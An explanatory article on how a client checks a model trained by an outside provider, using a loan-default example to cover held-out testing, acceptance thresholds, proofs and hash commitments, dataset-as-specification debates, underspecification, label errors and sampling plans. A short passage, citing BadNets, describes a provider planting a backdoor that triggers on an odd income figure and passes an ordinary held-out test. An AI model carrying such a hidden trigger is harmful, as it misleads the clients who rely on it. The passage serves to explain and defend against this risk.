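# Ground-truth datasets as task specifications: how a client can check a model trained by someone else

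## What does it mean to delegate a task by giving examples of it?

A ground-truth dataset is a set of inputs, each paired with the output that its owner treats as correct. For example, it might pair photographs with the names of what they show, or old loans with a record of whether the borrower repaid. Machine-learning developers use such datasets to train models, adjusting a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. They also use them to test models. Testing matters most when the organisation that wants a model (the client) has paid another organisation (the provider) to train it, because the client cannot assume that the provider is honest or careful.

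Clients accept that risk because training takes hardware and skill that many of them lack. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that pays a company with large computing resources to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to the start-up's teaching data.

In a simpler, invented example, a lender has records of 20,000 past loans. Each record contains the application and the loan's outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", and one loan in five defaulted. The lender hires a provider to train a classifier, a model that sorts each new application into one of those two groups.

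The lender can specify default prediction only by handing over the outcomes of past loans, because it has no program that computes the right answer. A new applicant will either repay or not, but nobody can compute which on the day of the application, and the lender's loan officers could not write down a rule that reproduces 20,000 outcomes. If the lender had instead wanted the monthly instalment on each loan in its books, it could have written a program and rented a computer to run it. The program would determine the right answer for every loan, so a provider that returned a different figure would be wrong, and the lender could show this by running the program itself on the disputed loan.

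Companies that sell training make the same case for examples. Google Cloud has recommended training on examples when a client has intuitions about a task that are hard to put into written instructions. In *Cortex Training*, the software company Snowflake describes a customer-service model that learns how the work should go from successful conversations, so nobody has to spell out each step.

The drawback of this convenience is that the usual way of checking outsourced computing does not establish whether the model is good, which is what the client cares about. Cryptographic protocols let a provider prove that it ran a given program correctly. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, point out that such a proof guarantees nothing about the quality of a trained model. The proof is still valid if the provider trained on skewed data.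 Even with flawless data and a flawless run, the model may perform badly.

### Supervised learning, true error and measured error

Training on inputs paired with correct outputs goes by the name of supervised learning. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, set it out as follows. There is a target mapping *g* from inputs to correct outputs, which nobody can write down. There is a model *f* with parameters θ. The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and a loss function ℓ puts a number on how far an output lies from the correct one. Training looks for the θ that makes the total loss

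ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

as small as possible, in the hope that *f* will then also agree with *g* on inputs outside the list. For large networks nobody knows how to find the best θ exactly, and developers rely on costly procedures that usually find a good one. Two honest providers with the same examples may therefore return different parameters, and neither has made a mistake.

The hope about inputs outside the list needs a precise form. The data distribution, D, is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct outputs occur in the setting the client cares about; for the lender, that is the stream of people who will apply for loans and what they will go on to do. The true error of a model *h* is the probability that it gets a fresh case from D wrong:

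err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The lender cannot compute this number, because that would require data on every future applicant. It can instead compute the share of a list of known cases that the model gets wrong, and use this measured error as an estimate.

The error a client measures depends heavily on which list of examples it uses for the check. Imagine a model that stores every training record, looks the answer up, and answers "repaid" to any application it has not seen. Its measured error on the training data is zero, though it has learned nothing about lending. On new applicants it is wrong about every defaulter, which is one case in five. Real models also drift towards this behaviour, which developers call overfitting. The client can detect it by splitting the ground-truth dataset before training begins, giving the provider one part as training data and keeping the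 rest as a held-out set used only for checking. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for business customers, recommends the same split and adds that both parts should contain roughly the same variety of inputs and answers.

The estimate depends on how well the held-out set represents D. If the lender's records all date from years of low unemployment and the next applicants arrive in a recession, the error has been measured on the wrong population. The estimate also has sampling error, which shrinks as the held-out set grows.

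### The exchange and the acceptance test

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, wrote this arrangement down as a protocol between a "user" and a "trainer". Their account of the market is that of 2017, but the protocol remains the plainest statement of what a client does:

1. The client sends the provider a description of the model it wants: how many layers, how large each one is, and which function each unit applies. The training data go to the provider as well, by upload in the cloud services of the time.
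2. The provider trains and sends back a set of parameters.
3. The client runs the resulting model on its held-out set, which the provider has not seen, and works out the accuracy (one minus the measured error).
4. The client accepts the model if the accuracy is at least a*, a figure fixed by the client or agreed between the two, and otherwise rejects it.

The figure a* is the acceptance threshold. Gu and colleagues name several places it can come from: the client's domain knowledge or business needs, the accuracy of a simpler model that the client trained in-house, or a service agreement with the provider. The in-house model deserves more use than its minor place in the paper suggests, because an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, a classifier that answers "repaid" to every application scores 80% for the lender.

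Suppose the lender sends 18,000 records to the provider and keeps 2,000. A basic statistical model fitted by the lender's own staff reaches 86% accuracy on the 2,000 records, and the lender sets a* at 90%. The provider's model gets 160 of the 2,000 wrong, which is a measured accuracy of 92%, so the lender accepts it.

Two details have changed since the protocol appeared. First, clients now seldom describe a network from scratch. They pick a base model already trained on vast amounts of general data, and the provider fine-tunes it, which means adjusting it to the client's examples. Much of the finished model's behavior therefore comes from data the client didn't choose. Second, on some services the parameters never leave the provider. OpenAI, for example, gives a customer an identifier for sending inputs to the customer's fine-tuned model, so the customer runs step 3 on the provider's machines,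 and the held-out inputs pass through them.

### What the provider brings

"Outsourced training" covers arrangements that differ in how much the client gives up. In the most limited arrangement, the provider contributes only computing power. Tinker, a service of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, comes close to this, though it also provides the list from which the client picks its base model. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the client controls its data and its training program, including the loss function. The program calls four functions on Tinker's machines, which generate output from the model, compute the direction in which each parameter should move, move the parameters, and save the state of the training. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar division of labour, and Snowflake offers one in public preview. Such an arrangement is partly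 delegation of the older kind, since the client wrote the training program and can say exactly what a correct run of it would be. But the program produces a model, and no program defines which of the model's answers are right.

More often, the provider also supplies the training method. The client uploads labelled examples, chooses a base model and a few settings, and gets back a tuned model. Google Cloud sells this service for its Gemini models, typically with hundreds to thousands of examples. It tells clients that their data should reflect how the model will be used in production, which in effect means that the examples should come from D. It also offers a variant in which the client supplies code that scores the model's answers, an approach between a written rule and a list of examples.

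OpenAI is phasing out its comparable service. It closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, so the client may have accepted a model whose lifetime the provider decides.

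The provider can also contribute data. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that promises to train on a large, high-quality collection the client does not have. Amazon has sold a similar service since December 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced its general availability. The service mixes a client's data with data that Amazon selected, and the client can start from one of Amazon's checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training. AWS's documentation still described the service in early September 2026. However, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon is retiring most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single new one, which makes the service's future less certain.

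The lender's acceptance test is the same in all of these arrangements, a 90% threshold on 2,000 records, but they differ in how much else the lender could check. If it wrote the training program and supplied all the data, it can in principle repeat the training. If the provider added its own records of other people's loans, the lender cannot say what an honest repetition would involve unless the provider discloses those records.

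### Four questions about the model that comes back

A lender that accepts a model with a score of 92% has learned only whether the model is accurate on cases like those in the lender's records. The lender may want to know other things about the model, and could easily mistake a good score for evidence of them.

One is whether the model is as good as it could have been. Some default is down to redundancy or illness, which no application form foretells, so no model will reach zero error. Perhaps 7% is the floor and the provider did excellent work; perhaps a competent provider would have got to 4%. To make this exact, fix a hypothesis class H, the set of models among which the training is meant to find a good one, and write err(H) for the lowest true error that models in the class can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The provider's model *h* is good enough, up to a tolerance ε, if

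err(h) ≤ err(H) + ε.

The held-out set gives the lender an estimate of the model's error, but no direct estimate of err(H), the lowest error any model in the class can achieve. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, a model with an error of 15% could be superb or very poor by the standard of its class.

The client may also want to know whether the provider trained the model as agreed, but the model's accuracy doesn't show whether it did. A provider might cut the training short to save money or add data of its own, both of which Srivastava and colleagues list among the risks. If the lender's contract forbids the use of other lenders' records, for example, a provider could produce a better model by breaking that clause than by keeping to it.

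The last question is whether the model is safe on inputs that nobody tested. Two thousand records are a tiny sample of the applications that someone could submit. Some of the rest are just rare, but the provider may have prepared others to trigger a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs do not reveal. For instance, a classifier might approve any application with a particular odd figure in the income field. If no record in the held-out set contains that figure, the model can have the backdoor and still score 92%.

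### Provers, verifiers and commitments

For some of these questions, the client can ask the provider for a proof. The prover is the party that makes a claim, usually the provider, and the verifier is the party that checks it, usually the client. A proof here consists of one or more messages sent under fixed rules, called a protocol, after which the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. A useful protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that a prover who makes a true claim and follows the rules will almost always convince the verifier. Soundness means that no prover, even one that breaks the rules, has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim. The protocol must also take the client less work than redoing the training, because a client that could do that would probably not have outsourced it.

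Peng and colleagues distinguish proofs that the model's parameters came from the declared training procedure, proofs that a reported score is the model's actual score on a declared test set, and proofs that a single output came from the declared model. Many of the systems they review use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The lender's provider could use one to prove the model's score without disclosing the model's parameters.

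All such claims refer to "the model" or "the dataset", and a dishonest party could quietly change what those words refer to. The provider might prove a score for one model and deliver a cheaper one. The lender might swap harder cases into its held-out set after the test to avoid paying. A commitment prevents this. Its simplest form is a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one digit in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Before the test, the provider sends the lender the hash of its parameters, and the lender sends the provider the hash of its held-out records. Once one side discloses its file, the other can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

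The same device can commit a provider to a whole training run. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the provider hashes the checkpoints it saves during training, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one string is left that depends on all of them. An auditor who repeats the training and gets the same string knows that every checkpoint matches. If the strings differ, the two sides can trace the difference back through the pairs to the first checkpoint that doesn't match. A provider can still commit to a bad model, but it can't claim later that it meant a different one.

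## How completely does a set of examples state what the client wants?

Safety engineers faced this question before most buyers of models did, because the rules for certifying aircraft, trains and cars depend on someone being able to write down what each component is for. Engineers certify a system by assembling evidence that it performs its intended function correctly and safely. The specification states that function, and they check everything else against it. The lender, like most clients who provide examples, has no written statement of what the model should do.

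*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and others, considers a system that must detect pedestrians. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs, although a braking system should detect them too. Writing "person" instead includes them, but the engineers then need a definition of "person", and the dictionary offers "human", which also needs defining. Vague words are a problem in ordinary specifications too, but they do more harm when the requirement concerns a human being and the system receives an image. The working group concludes that labelled images may have to supply what the words leave out, that in some cases they are the only statement of the requirement anyone can give, and that the dataset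 is therefore part of the specification.

### A function given as a list

One can define a function by stating a rule, such as "square the number", or by listing each input with its output (1 gives 1, 2 gives 4, 3 gives 9). If the list covers every permitted input, it defines the function as exactly as the rule does. A ground-truth dataset is also a list of inputs and outputs, but it leaves out most of the permitted inputs.

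Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) write in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* that the dataset may be the complete specification when engineers can describe a behaviour only through pairs of inputs and outputs. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, more cautiously describe training data as detailed requirements, a level below the written ones.

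*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, argues that a training set cannot replace a specification, because the set covers only its own members while a specification can cover infinitely many cases. The earlier *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) calls such a set "necessarily incomplete", but accepts that functions such as perception need machine learning anyway. It recommends setting requirements for the training set and measuring how much the set covers. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports that this had become common practice and describes the result as a partial specification.

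The objection is correct about inputs outside the list, and supporters of the certification view do not deny it. But they add that if the dataset is even a partial specification, someone has to review it as one before anyone trains a model on it.

### What a reviewer asks of the dataset

A reviewer would check whether the lender's 20,000 records are valid, complete, representative and free of unwanted content. Mattioli and colleagues found no consensus on how to divide up data quality, but most proposals include these four properties in some form, though the names vary.

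Validity means that the recorded output is correct. For the lender, this depends on a convention about whether a loan repaid four months late counts as "defaulted". If two branches followed different conventions, their records contradict each other and no model can satisfy both.

Completeness means that the list leaves out no kind of case that matters. Aviation has long required this of navigation databases, and Picard and colleagues point out that the criterion there is easy to state: all the runways and taxiways of all the airports in a country. A model usually has infinitely many possible inputs, so Picard and colleagues replace strict completeness with a statistical rule about sampling. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests dividing the space of operating conditions into small boxes and checking how much data each contains. The number of boxes multiplies with every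 condition added, a problem that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses. If the lender describes an applicant by ten quantities and divides each into five ranges, it has 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million, and its 20,000 records can fill at most 0.2% of them.

A dataset is representative if cases occur in it in about the same proportions as in use. This can work against completeness. If one applicant in 10,000 is a recently bankrupt farmer, a representative set of 20,000 contains about two such people, which is too few to learn from or to test on. Representativeness is also hard to establish. Delseny and colleagues observe that nobody can show that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. The lender faces this problem because it knows outcomes only for the loans it granted. Future applicants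 will include people like those it turned away, and it cannot tell from its records whether those people would have repaid.

Nobody can prove that a dataset represents an unknown population, so EASA's draft objectives have the applicant declare a distribution for the input space. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) summarises the objectives as treating data as representative if they follow that distribution, which an auditor can check with statistical tests of fit. Experts must still judge whether the declared distribution matches the world.

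Unwanted content is anything in the examples that teaches a behaviour the client would reject if it noticed. Old lending records, for example, may contain a postcode that closely tracks religion. One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said that tools exist for balancing out discrimination, but that developers must know beforehand which attributes to protect. The examples can't supply that list, because a law or a policy forbids the use of religion whether or not it predicts default.

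Picard and colleagues propose three documents to organise the review: a standard with general rules for datasets, a specification of what this particular dataset must contain, and a plan for verifying that it does. They tried the approach on a system that reads railway light signals from a camera image. The work needs an expert in the application, an expert in the equipment that collects the data and an expert in machine learning. The lender may employ the first two, but it hired the provider partly because it lacked a machine learning expert.

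Practice lags behind these proposals. Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said they had no guidelines for selecting data and got little help from safety standards. They found out which data they needed by training a model, looking at its failures and collecting more data.

### Where the aviation rules stand

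Aviation is close to having a formal standard. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides for the US aviation regulator (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) notes that engineers expect regulators to accept compliance with the standard as compliance with the coming rules.

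The rules are also drafts. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) dates its first regulatory proposal to 10 November 2025 and says the proposal includes data management because a trained model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Comments closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, the agency also published a new version of its non-binding guidance, the Concept Paper, which covers more techniques and more autonomous systems, and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

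### Counting the functions that fit

An incomplete list of examples can leave many functions possible. If the lender reduced every application to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications. A function that predicts "repaid" or "defaulted" gives one of two answers for each application, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions.

Now give the provider 100 different applications with their correct answers. These fix 100 of the 1,024 entries and leave 924 free, so

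2¹⁰²⁴ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁹²⁴

functions agree with every example. That is a number with 279 digits. Take any application outside the 100: exactly half of the remaining functions answer "repaid" and half answer "defaulted". Counted this way, the examples contain no information about any case except themselves. Each further example halves the number of candidates, and only the complete list of 1,024 brings it down to one.

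In real lending, two applicants with identical answers may have different outcomes, so the function to be learned is the more likely outcome for each kind of applicant. This does not make the gap between what the examples state and what the client wants any smaller.

A held-out set doesn't remove this ambiguity either. If those 100 applications include the ones the lender kept back, a model that answers all of them correctly is still one of 2⁹²⁴ functions that do so. The client can use the held-out score to estimate the model's error, but not to identify which of these functions the model computes.

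### What closes the gap, and who chose it

Training works in practice because developers bring assumptions that the examples don't contain. The most obvious is the hypothesis class, which limits the functions they consider. Suppose the provider considers only rules of the form "predict 'repaid' if at least *k* of the ten answers are favourable". There are twelve such rules, for *k* from 0 to 11. If the 100 examples include applicants with every possible number of favourable answers, at most one rule fits them all, whereas 2⁹²⁴ functions fit the same examples without this restriction. The rule that fits may still be a bad one, since the twelve may not include a good one.

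The training method further narrows which functions the model is likely to learn. A large network can represent an enormous number of functions that fit the data, but training reaches some of them far more readily than others. Prior knowledge comes from both the choice of which facts to record about an applicant and the data used to train the base model.

Delseny and colleagues list the choices that influence learning: how to collect the data, which inputs to use, the class of functions, the search procedure, the loss function and the measure of performance. Each choice introduces a bias, which they regard as inherent in learning. They distinguish three resulting errors. An approximation error arises when no function in the class comes close to the target. An estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. An optimisation error arises when the search does not find the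 best function available for those data.

They also suggest that a model's structure and settings, like its data, could count as detailed requirements. The lender supplied the examples for its outsourced model and perhaps picked a base model from a menu, but the provider chose most of the rest. So on the certification view, the provider has written part of the lender's specification, a part the lender may never have seen.

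### Models that tie on the test

Even if a provider fixes all these choices, they may not determine the function. Suppose that in the lender's records every long-standing customer applied at a branch and every new customer applied online. One model predicts repayment from the length of the relationship and another from the place of application. They agree on every training and held-out record, because both sets come from the same files and contain the same coincidence. They disagree on 512 of the 1,024 possible applications, those in which a long-standing customer applies online or a new customer applies at a branch. If the lender closes its branches, long-standing customers have to apply online, and the second model starts rejecting them.

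D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. To look for it, they repeated the same training while changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. They then compared the models on stress tests, sets of inputs built to probe one particular property. Image classifiers that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs differed more on artificially degraded ones, and the paper reports similar differences in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

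In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying the random seed. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual development set. A stress test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A client who set an acceptance threshold on the ordinary test could not have distinguished the best of these models from the worst. BERT is small by present standards, so the figures show that the effect exists but are little guide to its size in a current system.

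*Model Multiplicity* (2022), by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, applies the point to decisions about people. Models of equal accuracy can treat the same individual differently, which makes the outcome look arbitrary to that person but also lets the developer choose the fairer model without losing accuracy. Two models that each get 160 of the lender's 2,000 held-out records wrong both score 92% on the acceptance test. If they share 100 of those errors, each has 60 of its own, and they disagree on 120 people. If they share none, they disagree on 320.

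The place of application in the lender's records is a shortcut feature, which means it correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial case from Siemens. A sensor device detected cooling faults in electric motors from vibration. This works when a broken fan blade both shakes the motor and cuts the airflow, but some mechanical faults shake the motor and leave the cooling intact. If a model is trained only on records of broken fans, nothing in its training data requires it to distinguish these faults from cooling faults.

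### Wrong answers in the answer key

So far the recorded outputs have been correct. Suppose instead that a share *r* of the held-out labels is wrong at random, independently of the model's own mistakes. With two possible answers, a model with error *e* then has an expected measured error of

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e + r(1 − 2e).

If 5% of the lender's labels are wrong, a flawless model scores about 95%, and a model that is wrong on 8% of cases appears to be wrong on 12.2%. The second model fails the lender's 90% threshold, though it would have passed with clean labels. A model needs a true error rate below about 5.6% to pass. Random labeling mistakes lower scores and narrow the gaps between them, but on average the better model still scores higher.

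Systematic labeling mistakes can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose a clerk recorded a loan as "defaulted" whenever a customer paid it off early by moving to another bank, and 100 of the 2,000 held-out records contain this error. Model A has learned to predict who actually repays, while Model B has learned to reproduce the clerk's error, which also appears in the training records.

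| | Errors on the 1,900 correct records | Answers on the 100 wrong records | Measured accuracy | Accuracy against real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | Match the real outcomes | 89% | 94% |
| Model B | 160 | Repeat the clerk's error | 92% | 87% |

The lender rejects A and accepts B. More records from the same clerk would only make it surer of the wrong choice.

For many tasks, a correct answer can take many forms, so the answer key is a grader, a program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, a model proposes a repair to some software and automated tests judge it. OpenAI audited the set in February 2026, examining the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark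 that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, on which a correct solution could be marked wrong. Because the audit concentrated on failures, it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Initial expert review doesn't rule out such errors. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected edition, published in June in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Few people can check a research-level answer, so a wrong one can go unnoticed for a long time. A client with an unusual task is in a similar position if its own staff are the only people who know the right answers.

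### Repairs and their limits

The obvious way to correct bad labels is to have several people label each case and take the majority answer. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. The gain depends on that independence. Three annotators who have all read that a pedestrian is a person going on foot will all leave out the man in the wheelchair, so the majority label will be wrong too. Disagreements among annotators are often more useful than the majority answer, because if careful people disagree about a case, the instructions probably didn't settle it. For loans, a better check is to compare the records with a second source, such as payment histories. Delseny and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the same attribute in different ways, and warn that the true value may be unknown.

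Written requirements can supply information that no number of examples would. In the motor case, Heyn and colleagues worked with engineers from Siemens to draw a diagram of causes and effects, then derived requirements from it: the training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault, and the model must not classify based on vibration alone. The lender could write equivalent rules about branches. The method depends on someone already knowing the causes, and the paper leaves open how to tell when a diagram includes enough of them. It also doesn't measure whether a model trained to meet these requirements performs better.

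Clients also need help with the written part. A data scientist in Vogelsang and Borg's interviews said that customers don't understand the performance measures. The interviewee in finance reported that customers usually preferred a model that could be explained to them, even if it had somewhat less predictive power. An accuracy threshold doesn't capture this preference, so a provider who sees only the threshold has no reason to honour it.

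A client can check a requirement by running behavioural test cases. The lender could take 500 applications, change only the place of application from "branch" to "online", and require that the prediction stay the same. It needs no loan outcomes, and the altered applications can contain combinations of values that never occurred in its records. The test would expose the model that relied on branches, which the held-out set could not do.

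Tests of specific behaviours are better at finding faults than at guiding their repair. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) note in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* that, in earlier work, fine-tuning language models on test cases improved the behaviours those cases covered but often failed to improve others and made general performance worse. They instead gave models the requirements in words, as 144 short instructions, such as that typing errors in a question should not affect the answer. Across seven models, the instructions lowered average performance in those with fewer than about 3 billion parameters and raised it in the larger ones. No combination of model and prompt improved on every task.

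One of their tasks, classifying the sentiment of a sentence, also shows how a dataset and its tests can specify different things. The dataset allowed only "positive" and "negative", while the test suite also expected "neutral". The task's instructions listed people's names and places as irrelevant to sentiment but omitted the names of organisations, which are just as irrelevant.

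## How many held-out examples does it take to accept or reject a model?

A client can use a list of examples to estimate how often a particular model will be wrong, even if the list specifies the task incompletely. The provider's model made 160 mistakes on the lender's 2,000 held-out records, a measured error of 8%, but the lender cares about the true error, the model's error rate on future applicants. If the records are independent draws from the same distribution as those applicants, and the provider fixed the model before anyone ran it on the records, probability theory limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true error.

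### From the measured error to the true error

Write *e* for the true error and *ê* for the measured error on *n* examples. Each example contributes a number Z, which is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so *ê* is the average of *n* independent numbers with expected value *e*. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far such an average strays from its expected value. For any positive λ, the average exceeds *e* by *t* or more exactly when exp(λn(ê − e)) is at least exp(λnt). A quantity that is never negative reaches *k* times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of the exponential is a product of *n* equal factors, and so

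Pr[ê − e ≥ t] ≤ exp(−λnt) · (E[exp(λ(Z − e))])ⁿ.

Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when Z lies between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4t then makes the bound as small as possible, at exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers a measured error that is too low, and adding the two cases gives

Pr[|ê − e| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

To be 95% confident, the client sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for *n*, which gives n = ln(40)/(2t²), or about 1.84/t². Estimating the error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 2,050 examples, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,450. Tripling the precision requires nine times as many examples. The formula does not depend on the model's size, so the client needs no more examples to test a huge network than to test a ten-line rule.

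With 2,000 records the margin is 3.04 points, so the lender can place the true error between about 5% and 11%. An error of 11% would miss the lender's threshold of 90% accuracy, so the lender can't be confident that the model passes.

Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is largest. The number of errors in *n* independent examples follows the binomial distribution, so the client can calculate the probabilities exactly:

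Pr[at most c errors] = Σ C(n, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* examples out of *n*. The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out any value of *e* that would make 160 or fewer errors, or 160 or more, less than 2.5% likely. For the lender it runs from 6.8% to 9.3%. An error rate of 10% is now outside the interval, so the lender has good evidence that the model meets its threshold.

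The calculation is simplest when the model makes no errors on the held-out examples. A model with true error *e* gets all *n* examples right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *e* exceeds roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 2,000 records is therefore compatible with a true error of up to 0.15%, or one applicant in 670. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, a client needs about 30,000 examples and no errors on any of them.

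### Choosing the threshold

An interval describes a model after the test, but the client also has to choose an acceptance rule before it. Any rule can pass a bad model or fail a good one. Factory inspectors have the same problem with deliveries of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the subject, describes a plan by two numbers, the sample size *n* and the largest number of defects *c* at which the buyer still accepts the delivery. The buyer and supplier agree on a tolerable defect rate, and the buyer chooses a higher rate it wants to reject. The usual plan has a 5% chance of rejecting a delivery at the tolerable rate (the producer's risk) and a 10% chance of accepting one at the higher rate (the customer's risk).

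The lender's plan is n = 2,000 and c = 200. From the binomial formula, these are a model's chances of passing:

| True error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99.9% |
| 9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 11% | 8.0% |
| 12% | 0.3% |

Inspectors plot such figures as an operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, plots one for a sample of 52 parts with up to 3 defects allowed. It assumes that the batch is very large compared with the sample, which is reasonable for the lender because applicants keep arriving.

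A model whose true error equals the threshold passes about half the time, so the threshold has to lie between the tolerable and the intolerable rate. Suppose the lender would be content with a true error of 9% and would lose money at 11%. If it set the threshold at 9%, it would reject almost half of the models with a true error of 9%. At 11%, it would accept about half of the models that lose it money. With a threshold of 10%, or 200 errors, it rejects the 9% model 5.6% of the time and accepts the 11% model 8% of the time. Allowing 201 errors changes these risks to 4.8% and 9.2%, which meets the customary standard.

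The client needs more examples when the two rates are closer together. The lender would need roughly 7,700 records to separate 9.5% from 10.5% with the same risks. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a similar case for a delivery of 500 parts with a tolerable rate of 5%. When the rate to be rejected falls from 15% to 8%, the sample grows from 51 parts to 226, nearly half the delivery.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a test of the same form in their theory of verified learning. For a target error ε, the client accepts if the model is wrong on at most 0.9ε of the examples. With a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², a model with true error up to 0.8ε passes and one with true error above ε fails, each with probability at least 90%. For ε = 10%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 11,500, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 1,600. The inequality is convenient for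 proofs, but a client paying for labels should use the exact calculation.

Clients can also save examples by testing in two stages. In one plan from the chapter, the inspector examines 88 parts, accepts the batch if at most 1 is defective, and rejects it if 4 or more are. Otherwise the inspector examines another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most 4 defective parts in total. The customer's risk is almost the same as for a single sample of 134 parts, and the average number of parts inspected is lower at every defect rate. For the lender, a clear result in the first stage would leave the second set of records available for testing a later model. The lender has to fix the rules for both stages beforehand, because stopping whenever the score looks good would invalidate the probabilities.

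### What an average hides

Suppose 1% of applicants are self-employed people in their first year of trading. The lender's 2,000 records would contain about 20 of them. Even getting all 20 wrong would add only one percentage point to the model's overall error. If the model gets 2 of the 20 wrong, the exact 95% interval for its error on this group runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, which is too wide to base a decision on.

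The same thing happens on real test sets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, a 1,000-class collection that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Among the 31,448 photographs with a single valid label, 410 showed a toy, a drawing or another imitation of the object. The classifier EffNetV2 scored 88.8% on the whole set and 79.0% on those 410. If it had handled them as well as the rest, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.13 points.

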